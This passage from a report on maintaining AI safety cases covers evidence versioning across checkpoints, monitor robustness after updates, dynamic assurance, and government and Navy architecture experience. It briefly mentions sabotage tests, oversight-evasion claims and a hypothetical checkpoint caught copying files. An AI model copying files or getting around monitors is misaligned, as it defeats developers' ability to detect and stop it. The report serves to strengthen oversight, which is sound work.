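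Chaturvedi and colleagues' August 2026 review covers 122 studies, of which they rated only 28 as high quality. Few studies tested whether human oversight stops harmful outputs, and researchers often call for a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person reviews, when, with what information and with what authority to overrule. What happens after a failure, including sanctions and redress, received the least attention. Chaturvedi and colleagues combined the findings into a Layered Accountability Architecture Framework, with layers for the model's origins, the application built on it, human review, and governance and redress. Every layer needs named people, traceable records and continuous monitoring. They compared the framework with fourteen existing frameworks and standards, and none of the fifteen has a reported test in actual deployment.

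One of their suggestions is to measure how long reviewers take and how often they overrule what they review, which would take little work for a developer that already stores dated approvals. If Ines had approved two hundred test reports, each within a minute of receiving it, Tom would have good reason to doubt that she had read them. A low rate of refusals is harder to interpret, since teams may be fixing problems before they ask for approval.

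The framework fits ordinary applications better than frontier training. It assumes that a person sees an output before anyone acts on it, as when a doctor reads an AI's summary of a patient's treatment options. But an AI agent may complete an action before any reviewer knows about it. Chaturvedi and colleagues say that reviewers would then have to authorise actions in advance, with a budget of permitted actions and a way to interrupt the agent and undo what it has done. A training run full of agents might need to be stopped at three in the morning, when Karl is asleep, so the record should also name who holds his power to stop it then.

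## Can evidence be traced from training through deployment to monitoring?

Whoever stops a run needs to know exactly which checkpoint was running, which safeguards were in place, and which monitoring rules applied. Each of these changes on its own schedule, so if a test result is filed only under the model's name, it may be unclear within weeks which combination was tested.

### Six things that need versions

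To trace evidence through a model's life, a developer has to keep versions of at least six kinds of item.

| Item | Example of a change | Evidence the change can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Staff remove documents about pathogens from the training text | Reviews of the data, and tests of every model trained on them |
| Checkpoint | More training alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Almost every test of how the model behaves |
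| Safeguard | Engineers loosen an output filter | Tests of the filter, and of the model with the filter on |
| Evaluation | Researchers correct the answer key | Every score that used the old key |
| Deployment setting | Staff give the model access to email | Claims about what the model can reach |
| Monitoring rule | An alert now takes three suspicious actions instead of one | Detection rates and false-alarm rates |

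People mistype version numbers, so it is safer for software to identify each file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes whenever they do. *Assay* (2026), a design for checking code written by AI agents, extends this to claims. It labels each claim with a hash of the relevant code and everything that code depends on, so software can check whether the claim is out of date by comparing two hashes. This would work for checkpoints and data sets, but less well for a safeguard made of people, since an on-call engineer can forget a procedure without any file changing.

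In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) treat an old test result as valid for a new release only if an authorised tester signed it, it was a pass and it hasn't expired. The test rules, the deployment setting and the hash of every declared input must also match those of the new release, so an unchanged checkpoint is not enough.

### When checkpoint B replaces checkpoint A

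Suppose a safety case argues that a model is safe for the developer's staff to use. The case has four sub-claims and twelve items of evidence, seven of which are about checkpoint A. After two more weeks of training, checkpoint B replaces checkpoint A.

| Sub-claim | Evidence about checkpoint A | Other evidence | After the switch to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model can't help a novice make a biological weapon | Knowledge test; trial with novices | None | Argue again |
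| 2. The model doesn't try to get around human oversight | Sabotage test; replayed coding sessions; outside testers' report | None | Argue again |
| 3. Staff would detect misbehaviour and stop it within five minutes | Monitor's detection rate; its false-alarm rate | Alert drill; on-call rota | Argue the part about detection again |
| 4. Outsiders can't steal the model | None | Access audit; break-in test; register of security keys | Stands |

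Once someone records that B replaces A, software can find the seven items about A and follow their links up to the sub-claims they support. Sub-claims 1 and 2 have lost all their evidence. Sub-claim 3 keeps the drill and the rota, because engineers respond to an alert in the same way whichever checkpoint caused it, but nobody knows whether the monitor would detect misbehaviour by B. The overall claim that the model is safe for staff fails until someone has dealt with all three sub-claims.

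A stale result may still be correct. B may have as little knowledge of weapons as A did, but nobody has shown this yet. Sub-claim 4 still stands because human testers carried out the break-in test. If they had used checkpoint A to look for security holes, the test would be an eighth stale item, since B might be better at finding them.

A new alert threshold would affect only the monitor's two measurements. A flaw in the training data would affect far more, because the data are linked to every checkpoint trained on them, and each checkpoint is linked to its tests. An investigator can also follow the links backwards. If the monitor detects B copying files in November, the investigator can trace the alert to the running copy, then to the checkpoint, the training run and the graders, and also to the claim that the alert contradicts.

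Somebody then has to decide which evidence to regenerate first. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests labelling each claim in advance with the effort needed to regenerate its evidence. After a change, engineers weigh that effort against the claim's importance to safety. For sub-claim 1, they might run the knowledge test overnight and keep B away from staff until they have finished a new trial with novices.

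### What missing links cost

Suppose a sub-claim needs five links. One connects the sub-claim to a test, three connect the test to the checkpoint, the evaluation version and the safeguards that were on, and one connects the checkpoint to its training data. If staff record each link with probability 0.9, the chance that they record all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. At 0.99, it is about 95 per cent. Four such sub-claims need 20 links, and the chance of a complete record is about 12 per cent at 0.9 and 82 per cent at 0.99.

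This calculation assumes that links go missing independently of one another. In practice the gaps probably cluster, because a team in a hurry may skip the whole form. If staff always recorded either all five links or none, 90 per cent of sub-claims would have a complete set, rather than 59 per cent. The other 10 per cent would have no links at all.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla measured how often this goes wrong in real projects. They replayed 38,083 changes in 714 public projects that use Data Version Control, a tool that reruns a step of a machine learning pipeline only when one of its declared inputs changes. Relying on the declared inputs avoided 83.4 per cent of the work. But in 3.3 per cent of the changes, the tool's rule reused a result even though the code or settings behind it had changed. This affected 31 per cent of the projects. They examined 40 of these cases by hand and confirmed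 an undeclared input in 36. The steps that evaluate a model, which produce the evidence for a safety case, were the most exposed to this error.

Stricter checks at release don't solve this problem. In a separate experiment with nine kinds of tampering or error, a check that applied all the conditions blocked eight and one that verified only signatures blocked three, but both missed an undeclared input. Having software read each program and add the files it imports to the list of inputs worked better. This cut stale reuse to 0.4 per cent of changes and still avoided 81.6 per cent of the work, compared with 45.3 per cent when everything was rerun after any unexplained change.

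A frontier developer should therefore have its training software record the links when a run starts, instead of asking researchers to fill them in. Its error rate could be very different from the study's, since the typical public project had only four steps. The study may also understate the problem, because its analysis couldn't detect every file a program opens.

Older industries often trace safety evidence by hand. De la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016), in *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, surveyed 97 practitioners in 16 fields about how they work out which safety evidence a change affects. They most often did it entirely by hand, and their most frequent complaint was poor software. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a literature review, also found manual work in industry, and observed that the available methods mark more of a safety case as affected than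 really is. If a developer's software raises too many false alarms, staff may start to ignore them.

### Software that keeps the record

The Composable Assurance Framework, which Zhao describes in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, is a design for building safety records into the software that trains and releases a model. It stores each result as a "formal safety assertion" with six fields: the property, a plain description, the measure, the value, the evidence and the context. For an image classifier, the measure might be its accuracy under a particular attack, and the value 0.85. The evidence field contains a hash of the model and a link to the test log, so anyone can check which model produced the score.

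Zhao gives three kinds of rule for combining assertions:

- *Propagation* carries an assertion through a change. A data set may simply be free of personal information or not. Once a model has learned from it, the question becomes how well the model resists attempts to extract what it memorised, so the software replaces the yes-or-no assertion with a score from a new test.
- *Aggregation* combines assertions about separate parts. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, the rule might give the pair the lower score.
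- *Dependency* makes one assertion conditional on another. A search model's accuracy counts only if its log shows that training finished properly.

The aggregation rule, though sensible, can overstate the system's reliability. Zhao calls the lower score conservative, but the system would be right only 40 per cent of the time if the two models failed on different inputs and it needed them to agree.

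Zhao's case study is a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation, meaning it looks up documents before it answers. It starts with 8,000 documents that have an accuracy score of 0.95, and the developer adds 2,000 from a source that scores 0.80. The software calculates the new score as (0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92, without a new test. It then checks the training log of the search model. After release, a monitoring service checks the facts in a sample of live answers, and the error rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent. The software alerts an engineer because the policy requires a rate below 3 per cent. Because the rate is also above 4 per cent, the software restores the previous version of the chatbot.

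This is a proof of concept, and its figures illustrate the method but don't measure how well it works. The last step might not help. Zhao suggests that errors rose because users had started asking about topics that the documents covered poorly, and the previous version would probably answer those questions no better. Zhao also accepts that some judgements, such as an ethical review, can't be reduced to a score, so the software would require an expert's signature for these before release.

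AdvoCATE, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, has had more practical use. *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* (Denney, 2024) lists several safety cases for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, including one for what it describes as the first such flight that the US aviation regulator approved in national airspace. The tool keeps a hazard log, a safety argument and an evidence log that records each item's version, status and dependencies.

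Denney and Pai's *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* describes AdvoCATE, a tool that stores the argument as a graph whose boxes have searchable labels, such as the regulation a claim relates to. In a demonstration on part of a drone's safety case, a search for regulations returned two branches that still lacked evidence. Search matters because these arguments are large. One slice of a drone's case had more than 500 elements. When a requirement or the result of a mathematical proof changes, AdvoCATE can regenerate the part of the argument it built from that input.

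The tool's developers have since added live data. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway with a camera. A safeguard meant to switch off the camera system when it misjudges the aircraft's position works in 24 of 32 tests, or 75 per cent. To free the runway sooner, the operators then let the camera system run for longer before the safeguard switches it off. By the original standard, the safeguard fails in 4 of the next 10 taxi operations. Combining the new results with the old lowers its success rate to (24 + 6) / (32 + 10), or about 71 per cent.

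Together with new data on how often the runway markings are hidden, this raises the estimated chance of running off the side of the runway by 49 per cent, from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, but the risk stays in the "low" category. When the operators relax the emergency braking too, the estimate reaches about 24 in 100,000, which is over the permitted limit even if no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call this "practical drift". Something similar could happen at a frontier developer if engineers kept raising an alert threshold because they were tired of being woken up.

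The numbers are illustrative, and combining them needs care. The 32 tests came before the operators changed the safeguard, so pooling them with the later results makes a safeguard that worked 6 times in 10 look better than it was. A developer that pooled tests of checkpoints A and B would make the same mistake if B behaved differently. The live part of AdvoCATE was also preliminary in 2024. That year, *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) described AdvoCATE as unable to maintain an assurance case, though Denney's June slides include tasks for updating and reviewing one.

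### Safety cases that change with the model

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that assurance cases traditionally assume that the system and its evidence are fairly stable and that people are in charge of changes. None of these assumptions is safe when AI agents write code and summarise test results. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues called for research on when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. Company policy was still vague a year later. Google DeepMind's framework said that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asked for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

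Proposals for *dynamic* safety cases try to fill this gap by connecting claims to live measurements. Lee and colleagues include one in their pattern for models that keep changing. After every update, the developer has to argue again that the system "remains acceptably safe" by showing that it followed its change procedure, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that live safety indicators are within limits the developer set in advance. The evidence carries dates and links to earlier versions.

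The comparison between versions can miss a real decline, because the pattern requires only "no statistically significant degradation". If a model's failure rate doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, a test with 200 prompts would usually find no significant difference. It would be better to decide in advance how much worse the new version may be, and require enough tests to rule out a larger decline. Lee and colleagues set such a margin for their system that evaluates government tenders. A developer should also compare each new version with a fixed early one, because twenty small declines in a row could each pass and add up to a large one.

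The US defence department's AI office has helped to develop a broader process. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, start from the claim that a system, within its defined scope, will do its job without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The developer then works through three phases:

1. **Prepare.** The developer documents the system's architecture, AI components and stakeholders, breaks the main claim into smaller ones, and plans what evidence each needs. The plan also covers how to handle later changes.
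2. **Establish.** Staff test the system, fix what they find and test it again, building up the assurance case until the relevant stakeholders accept it.
3. **Maintain.** Staff monitor the system in use, and make sure that each site runs the correct configuration. They reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes, and when an unexpected risk appears.

An architecture model could supply much of the documentation for the first phase and track configurations in the third. Under the process, acceptance is temporary, which suits AI, and retraining is a modification that must be managed. However, the process doesn't specify roles, methods or acceptable levels of risk, and Kapusta and colleagues say it needs more detail before it can be applied. Each developer would also have to decide which changes count as "major", which is the hardest part for a frontier model.

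### A checkpoint is not a spare part

Engineers don't need to retest an aircraft's radio after replacing its tyres, because they know which parts interact. A neural network doesn't have such clear boundaries, since it uses many of the same weights for different tasks. A little training on customer service could change how a model answers questions about pathogens, even if no record links the two. To be cautious, a developer would have to treat nearly all evidence about the model's behaviour as out of date after every update. A developer that followed this rule and saved a new checkpoint each day would never finish its safety case.

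*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how well activation monitors work after a model is updated. These monitors are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect problems such as harmful requests. Duan trained monitors on two small open models, updated the models in twelve ways and tested the unchanged monitors again. Duan defined a large drop as a fall of at least 0.05 in AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor.

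Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, caused a large drop in monitor performance in 43 to 54 per cent of cases. Compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely did so in only about 1 to 3 per cent. The topic of the training predicted damage less reliably than the type of update did. Training on privacy did the most damage to monitors for personal information, but training on refusals left the monitors for refusals mostly intact. In a further test, adjusting for the shift in the model's internal activity repaired all 111 monitors that needed it, without new labelled examples.

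These models were far smaller than frontier ones, and Duan tested the monitors rather than the models' own behaviour. The results still suggest that a developer could set different rules for different updates, such as a full retest of every monitor after fine-tuning and a smaller check after compression.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term "assurance renewal" for deciding whether an earlier safety claim still applies to a changed system, and warns that a successful update is not evidence that the system is still safe. To apply a result from checkpoint A to a later checkpoint B, the developer therefore needs an additional claim that the result holds for B, with its own evidence and accountable owner.

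A direct comparison could provide some of that evidence. *RADE* (2026) proposes running both versions on a fixed set of requests and calculating

D = Pr[g_A(x) ≠ g_B(x)],

where g_A(x) is what version A does with request x, such as answer it, refuse it or pass it to a human. If 30 of 2,000 outcomes change, D is 1.5 per cent and staff can examine those 30 requests. As *RADE* acknowledges, the measure doesn't detect a change in the content of an answer, so a model that replaced harmless advice with dangerous advice would appear unchanged. Even if no outcome changed in 2,000 randomly chosen requests, the true rate could be as high as about 0.15 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At a million similar requests a day, that would be 1,500 changed outcomes.

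A wide safety margin is another reason to keep using a result for a while. If A scored far below the limit on the weapons test and B gets a similar score on a short version, the developer might reasonably postpone the full trial with novices. It couldn't reasonably postpone the trial if A had only just passed.

Test results from a stronger model can sometimes serve as evidence about a weaker one. If skilled testers couldn't get useful weapons advice from the stronger model with its safeguards off, the weaker one is unlikely to provide it. This reasoning doesn't work for the claim about human oversight, because a less capable model isn't necessarily more honest.

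All of these arguments are weaker than a new test, and weaker still if C inherits a result that B had inherited from A. A developer could limit this by recording the date and checkpoint of the last full test with each inherited result, and requiring a new test after a fixed number of updates.

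## What have architecture frameworks achieved where they were used?

Most evidence on whether architecture records are worth the effort comes from government departments and defence programmes, and it covers two activities. *Enterprise architecture* describes a whole organisation, including its processes, data, systems and staff roles. *Model-based systems engineering* (MBSE) describes one product, such as a submarine's combat system, in a stored model instead of a collection of documents. A frontier developer would need some of each, because linking a test to a checkpoint is much like product engineering, and linking a release to the people who approved it requires describing the organisation.

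The studies show what happened when large organisations built an architecture and tried to make decisions with it. None of them compares one framework with another, so they don't show whether UAF would serve a developer better than TOGAF.

### The Pentagon's business architecture

The US Department of Defense keeps a separate architecture for its office work, such as pay, hiring, purchasing, logistics and accounts. This *business enterprise architecture* sets out processes like "hire-to-retire", along with the rules and laws that apply to them. The department had good reason to want one, because several business systems often did the same job or stored the same data, and staff had to enter some of the data by hand. In 2015 it had about 2,179 of these systems, which cost roughly $10 billion a year.

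Congress gave the architecture legal force. Under the defence authorisation act for 2005, the department may not spend money on a business system costing more than $1 million until an official certifies that the system complies with the architecture. A frontier developer could apply the same kind of rule by refusing to start a training run without an entry in its register of models.

The results were poor for the money. *DOD Business Systems Modernization*, a 2013 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, said the department had spent more than ten years and at least $379 million on the architecture. GAO found that the architecture had only a limited effect on what the department bought, partly because the department had no detailed plan for developing it. For the 2013 financial year, the department certified more than 1,200 systems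 with $6.8 billion in funding without checking whether individual systems complied. The act also required programmes to streamline their working processes before spending money on software, but by the department's own account, only about 41 per cent of the systems had done this properly.

### What the managers thought of it

For *DOD Business Systems Modernization* (2015), a later report in the same series, GAO surveyed the 24 managers who oversaw groups of business systems in the Army, Navy and Air Force. All 24 replied, so the results don't depend on who chose to answer. But the results are the managers' opinions, and GAO did not compare them with how the systems performed.

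| What Congress wanted the architecture to do | Effective (%) | Neither (%) | Ineffective (%) | No basis to judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the department comply with the law | 50 | 25 | 17 | 8 |
| Guide the building of systems that work together | 38 | 29 | 29 | 4 |
| Produce timely, reliable information for managers | 25 | 25 | 33 | 17 |
| Combine budget, accounting and programme information | 21 | 17 | 38 | 25 |
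| Constrain the building of systems that work together | 13 | 58 | 13 | 17 |

In the last row, only three managers rated the architecture effective at constraining new systems, three rated it ineffective, and fourteen chose neither. That looks more like indifference than hostility. Everyone had to certify against the architecture, but most managers apparently didn't notice it changing what anyone built.

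Their complaints were mostly practical. Nineteen of the 24 said that the usability of the compliance software was at least a moderate challenge, and eighteen said the same of frequent changes to the architecture. Seventeen had trouble getting training, and seventeen had trouble finding skilled staff. In their comments, managers described the architecture as overwhelming to review and unconnected to their work during the rest of the year. AI researchers would probably feel the same about a safety record they opened only when they needed an approval.

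There were some gains. One manager credited the architecture with saving $10 million a year by replacing several military housing systems with one. Another reported $11.5 million in savings from retiring 48 property and finance systems. Officials responsible for the architecture also said the department had turned down two proposed systems, partly because architecture reviews showed that existing systems could do the job. A shared description ought to help prevent such duplication, since the people proposing a system may not know that another office already has one like it.

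These sums are small beside $379 million, which the housing system alone would take about 38 years to repay. But they are examples that people happened to give, not a total, and GAO put no dollar figure on the two refusals. Even so, only seven managers said the architecture had reduced the number of applications to at least a moderate extent, and only five said it had produced financial benefits to that extent.

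### The 2026 guidebook

The department did start to check claims of compliance. In 2019 it showed GAO that reviewers were identifying systems with missing or invalid data, and that programmes had to correct the data within 90 days to have their funding certified.

This did not fully solve the problem. GAO's *Financial Management* (2023) warned that approvals could still become a "check the box" exercise, because the department's guidance didn't fully explain how officials should confirm that a system met the legal requirements. Some of the records were also wrong. Of 208 systems the department had identified as relevant to its financial audit, 71 were recorded as not subject to the audit requirement. A separate database listed at least 58 of those 71 as relevant to the audit. GAO found the contradiction by comparing two sets of records, which software could do every night if the records were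 linked.

Responsibility for the work also changed repeatedly. In February 2018 the department gained a chief management officer with broad authority over business operations, but the post no longer existed three years later. The department planned to publish a guidebook to the architecture by June 2024, postponed it to the 2025 financial year, and then blamed a further delay on the federal government shutdown.

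The Department of War finally published its *DoW Business Enterprise Architecture Guidebook* (2026) in April, under the department's new name. The guidebook divides the architecture into three layers. The chief information officer sets department-wide definitions of capabilities, processes, data, standards and measures of performance. Senior officials then add detail for their own areas, such as finance or personnel. The Army, Navy and other components link their systems to these definitions. One repository holds the definitions and links, and architects can use DoDAF views for particular parts of the architecture.

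Much of the guidebook seems to respond to the 2015 survey. It says the architecture is "not a compliance exercise" and that its value depends on how often it informs real decisions. In one example, a service such as the Army proposes a new system, and staff link it to the activities it would support. Software then finds existing systems linked to the same activities and shows what they cost, so the chief information officer can recommend using one of them instead. The department refused the two duplicate systems on similar grounds, so the method is plausible, but the guidebook's examples only describe how to use the architecture and don't report results.

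In its August 2026 status note, GAO rated its 2015 recommendation only "partially addressed". It accepted that the guidebook uses the survey's findings about the architecture, but the department had yet to show how and when it would make the planned improvements, or what it had done with the findings about streamlining its processes. More than eleven years after GAO surveyed the managers, the department has a better plan, but there is no evidence yet that the plan works.

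GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that 12 of the department's 24 major business technology programmes had reported cost increases since January 2023, with a median increase of $173.5 million. Savings of $10 million a year are small compared with these increases, but the increases don't show that the architecture failed, because programmes go over budget for many reasons.

### What other federal agencies could measure

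The Pentagon is an unusually large and difficult case, but smaller agencies also struggled to say what their architectures had achieved. GAO's *Organizational Transformation* (2012) examined 27 major agencies, including the Army, Navy and Air Force. Nearly all could state what their architecture was for, but only three had a full method for measuring its results, and another eight had part of one. Five had measured and reported a result at least once, and only the US Agency for International Development (USAID) did so regularly.

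Some of the others counted, for example, the architecture documents they had approved. GAO calls this an output, as opposed to an outcome that matters to the public. A frontier developer could make the same mistake by reporting that 98 per cent of its safety claims have evidence attached, because that figure doesn't measure how good the evidence is.

Several agencies did report savings:

| Agency | Reported saving | How the agency achieved it |
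|---|---|---|
| Defense | $179 million, 2008 to 2010 | Streamlined Navy business operations, retired old systems and stopped paying suppliers on paper |
| Interior | At least $80 million | Bought software licences and hardware jointly |
| Agriculture | $27 million over five years | Moved 120,000 email users to the cloud |
| USAID | $12.3 million, plus $9.5 million in avoided costs | Replaced separate personnel systems with a shared service |
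| Health and Human Services | About $21 million | Changed to a new telecommunications contract |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $1.3 million in avoided costs | Eliminated duplicate systems for planning staff work |

The largest figure makes the Pentagon's record look better than the 2015 survey does. But it is hard to know how much the architecture contributed, since the Navy could have stopped paying suppliers on paper without one. In the same review, GAO found the Pentagon had no metrics for the results of either of its department-wide architectures. Agencies told GAO they didn't know how to separate the effect of architecture from that of budgeting, strategic planning and project management. USAID has a stronger case than most for attributing savings to architecture, because its architecture team recommended moving the agency's email to the cloud, which it estimated would save a further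 $15.7 million.

Measurement was useful even when it showed no improvement. The Department of Housing and Urban Development wanted to reduce the number of technology products that did the same job. It counted them and found no decrease, so it knew where to concentrate. The Department of Health and Human Services found in 2010 that it was reusing 16 per cent of its services, but it never repeated the count, so it couldn't tell whether reuse was rising.

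The armed services also fell well short of GAO's standards for managing architecture programmes. GAO's *Organizational Transformation* (2011) compared them with 59 elements of good architecture management and found that the Air Force fully met 20 per cent and the Army 12 per cent.

After the 2012 review, the White House budget office told agencies to report what their architectures achieved, but later dropped the requirement in order to reduce paperwork. GAO eventually closed its recommendations to Defense, the three armed services, Commerce and Energy because those agencies had not acted on them. Other agencies did adopt a method for measuring results. In 2020, for example, the Department of Agriculture began regularly surveying its offices on how many old systems they had retired as a result of the architecture.

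### The Navy's submarine combat system

The strongest published success is a model of a product, the combat system of a modern American submarine, which connects sonar, imaging, weapon control and other equipment. It draws on 40 systems from 20 programme offices, and no central office has authority over all of them. The engineers who integrate the equipment update the design every year, with variants for different classes of submarine. Rogers and Mitchell (2021), in *MBSE delivers significant return on investment in evolutionary development of complex SoS*, report ten variants and well over ten million lines of code.

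SEBoK's *Submarine Warfare Federated Tactical Systems*, an article in an online reference work for systems engineers, describes how the engineers used to keep their requirements in a database and review them in spreadsheets with hundreds of columns and thousands of rows. In January 2010 they began a three-year project to replace these with a model in SysML, the engineering language that UAF extends. At first the model covered only the interfaces between the systems, meaning what each sends to the others and how.

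In 2013 the team prepared the same design twice, once with documents and once with the model, and compared the results. The engineers found many small differences and traced every one to an error in the document version. The first benefit of the model was accuracy. It had taken more work than the documents, and the savings came later.

Rogers and Mitchell measured those savings by comparing the 2010 update, which the team prepared with the requirements database, to the 2014 update, which it prepared with the model. The two jobs were reasonably similar, since both followed the same overall process under the same contract, added a new group of submarines, and covered a similar number of classes.

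| Measure | Result in 2014, compared with 2010 |
|---|---|
| Changes to interface requirements | 42 per cent more |
| Total hours of engineering work | 16 per cent more |
| Hours per change | 9.9, down from 12.1 |
| Interface defects found | 9 per cent fewer |

The saving per change was about 18 per cent, compared with the 13 per cent that a pilot study had predicted in 2009. If the 9 per cent fall in defects refers to the raw count, defects per change fell by about 36 per cent, because there were many more changes. The team also found more of the defects in laboratory tests and fewer during integration on the submarine, where they cost an estimated 1.6 to 4 times as much to fix.

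A saving of 2.2 hours per change matters only if a programme makes many changes. One that makes 5,000 a year would save 11,000 hours, roughly what six engineers work in a year. It would have to weigh this against the cost of the transition, which took three years and is not included in the comparison of the two updates.

The result also calls for caution because the comparison covers only two updates, and the engineers had four more years of experience by the second. It is not an outside evaluation either. Mitchell was a Fellow of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin when he presented the early modelling work in *Complex Product Family Modeling for Common Submarine Combat System MBSE* (2010). OMG's *Model-Based Systems Engineering Achieves a Positive Return on Investment*, an undated summary, reports that the team eventually produced about 30 per cent more designs a month on constant funding.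 OMG publishes SysML, so it also has an interest in the result.

Still, the team compared real work before and after the change, which hardly anyone else in this field has done. Its experience is also relevant to two choices a frontier developer would face.

The submarine engineers use their model to describe many variants of nearly the same design. They used to copy the current design for each new variant and edit the copy, so they had to repeat every later correction in all the copies. In the model, they record each variant as a list of differences from a common core, and a correction to the core reaches every variant automatically. A developer that runs one checkpoint on several clusters could record each running copy the same way, as the standard setup plus any differences, such as a missing output filter.

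The other choice is whether to link separate stores of information or combine them. The submarine team linked its requirements database to its system model, but synchronising the two could corrupt the data without careful management, and changes in corporate security policy could break the connection between servers. The engineers eventually moved the requirements into the model. Their experience counts against a frontier developer keeping its safety argument and architecture in separate models, though the developer's evidence would be harder to move into a single model than the submarine team's requirements were.

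### How often anyone measured the benefits

The submarine study stands out because so little of the literature contains measurements. Henderson and Salado (2021), in *Value and benefits of model-based systems engineering (MBSE)*, reviewed papers from the field's main journals and conferences and recorded whether each claimed benefit was measured, observed without formal measurement, cited from another source, or only asserted. Two thirds of the claimed benefits were only asserted, and only two papers reported measurements. Henderson and Salado concluded that the evidence was inconclusive. Rogers and Mitchell's submarine study is not one of the two papers with measurements, because it came out six months after the review.

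*Benchmarking the Benefits and Current Maturity of Digital Engineering/Model-Based SE*, a 2020 slide deck by McDermott, Hutchison and colleagues, gives more detailed counts from Henderson's doctoral research. Of 847 papers that mentioned model-based systems engineering, 360 named a benefit. Better traceability, the benefit a safety case needs most, was among the most common claims. Sixty-one papers asserted it, nine reported observing it and one reported measuring it.

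McDermott and colleagues also asked practitioners what business value they got from managing their models consistently. Seventy described a benefit, 18 said they had got none, and 23 did not answer. People who answer a survey about MBSE are probably keener on it than most engineers, so these figures may understate how often engineers get no value.

More recent work still offers little measured evidence of benefits. *A Road-Map for Transferring Software Engineering methods for Model-Based Early V&V* (2024) cites another study in which 86 per cent of authors discussed the value of MBSE without using any metric. In *What is the Return on Investment of Digital Engineering for Complex Systems*, Shefa and Topcu (2025) studied how the US Navy changes the design of its assets after production, and described most of the claimed benefits of digital engineering as anecdotal.

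The benefits may still be real. To measure them, a team has to record its hours and errors before it changes its methods, and few teams think to do this. Even fewer have the resources to do the same job twice, as the submarine engineers did in 2013. But a frontier developer that adopted an architecture model today would be relying mainly on engineers' opinions and one good case study.

### Why the submarine engineers did better

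Size explains part of the difference, since the Pentagon's architecture had to cover about 2,000 systems and the submarine model covered 40. Central control doesn't explain the contrast, because the submarine engineers had to reach agreement among 20 programme offices that they couldn't command. The Pentagon was in a fairly similar position with the armed services.

A better explanation is that the submarine engineers needed their model to do their jobs. They used it to work out what a proposed change would affect, and software generated most of their documents from it, so someone was likely to notice a wrong entry. The Pentagon's managers mainly dealt with the architecture when certifying compliance, and an error in a compliance form might cause no trouble until an auditor compared it with another database. This is another reason for a frontier developer to have its training software keep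 the record, since researchers would notice a wrong checkpoint number when the wrong checkpoint loaded.

The submarine team also started small, modelling the interfaces first and checking the model against the old documents before expanding it to other tasks. It simplified the modelling software for its own engineers and left the difficult modelling to a trained group. The managers in GAO's survey, by contrast, had to use a compliance tool for an architecture that kept changing, and most of them found the tool hard to use.

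These explanations fit the facts, but two cases can't prove them, because the two efforts also differed in purpose, size, funding and much else. The published record also probably makes product modelling look more successful, relative to enterprise architecture, than it was. People who run failed programmes have little reason to write journal articles about them, whereas GAO reports on the Pentagon whether things go well or badly.

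For a frontier developer, the evidence is better for connecting tests, checkpoints and safeguards, which resembles the submarine work, where a model reduced both effort and errors. The evidence is weaker for connecting decisions, owners and approvals. That is closer to what the Pentagon attempted, where the evidence mostly shows that people can fill in the forms without changing what they do.

### Hours and dollars, but hardly any safety

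Almost none of this research measured safety. GAO asked about money, duplicate systems and compliance, and Rogers and Mitchell counted hours and interface defects. An interface defect in a weapon control system could be dangerous, but the published figures don't separate dangerous defects from trivial ones. The slides by McDermott and colleagues list 48 kinds of benefit claimed for MBSE, but safety is not one of them. The closest is reduced risk, which 22 papers asserted, two observed and one measured. Risk in this literature can also mean the risk of finishing late or over budget.

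One anecdote comes from Seapower's *Systems Models Keep Submarines Mission Ready*, in which a member of a submarine antenna team recalls that a change to one subsystem put more strain on another. Each part still met its requirements, but the model showed that the risk of failure had gone up. The speaker says the team might eventually have found the problem without the model, but with it they found the problem early in the design.

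NASA has come closer to using models for safety itself, with the drone safety cases that engineers built in AdvoCATE. The aviation regulator approved one such flight, which shows that the tool can support an argument strong enough to satisfy a regulator. The approval isn't evidence that the flight was safer than it would have been with a safety case written in a word processor.

Accidents are too rare to settle the matter quickly, but a frontier developer could count how many affected safety-case claims people miss when a system changes. This would be a closer measure of safety than hours per change, because a developer that overlooks a claim may keep running an AI model based on a test of its predecessor. The developer could make ten changes to the system behind an existing safety case, such as replacing a checkpoint, loosening a filter and correcting an answer key. One team would look for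 the affected claims in ordinary documents and another in an architecture model, and someone who had identified those claims beforehand would count how many each team missed.

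## Would the cost and rigidity be worth it for an AI developer?

Until a developer runs such a trial, it has to judge from weaker evidence whether an architecture model would be worth the effort. Critics of frameworks say they take too much work and can't keep up with change. More seriously, critics of safety cases worry that a well-organised file can lead people to believe a dangerous system is safe.

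### Companies that use TOGAF without following it

Svyatoslav Kotusev, who researches enterprise architecture, thinks almost nobody follows TOGAF, including the organisations that say they do. *TOGAF-based Enterprise Architecture Practice* (Kotusev, 2018) draws on nine interviews and more than 200 documents to describe a large Australian university with about 500 IT staff and 20 architects, most of whom held TOGAF certificates. The university called TOGAF its key framework, but its director of architecture told Kotusev, "We do not use very much of TOGAF at all." It had adopted only one major recommendation, dividing the work into business, data, applications and technology, and had modified that. It used neither TOGAF's development cycle nor its scheme for documents.

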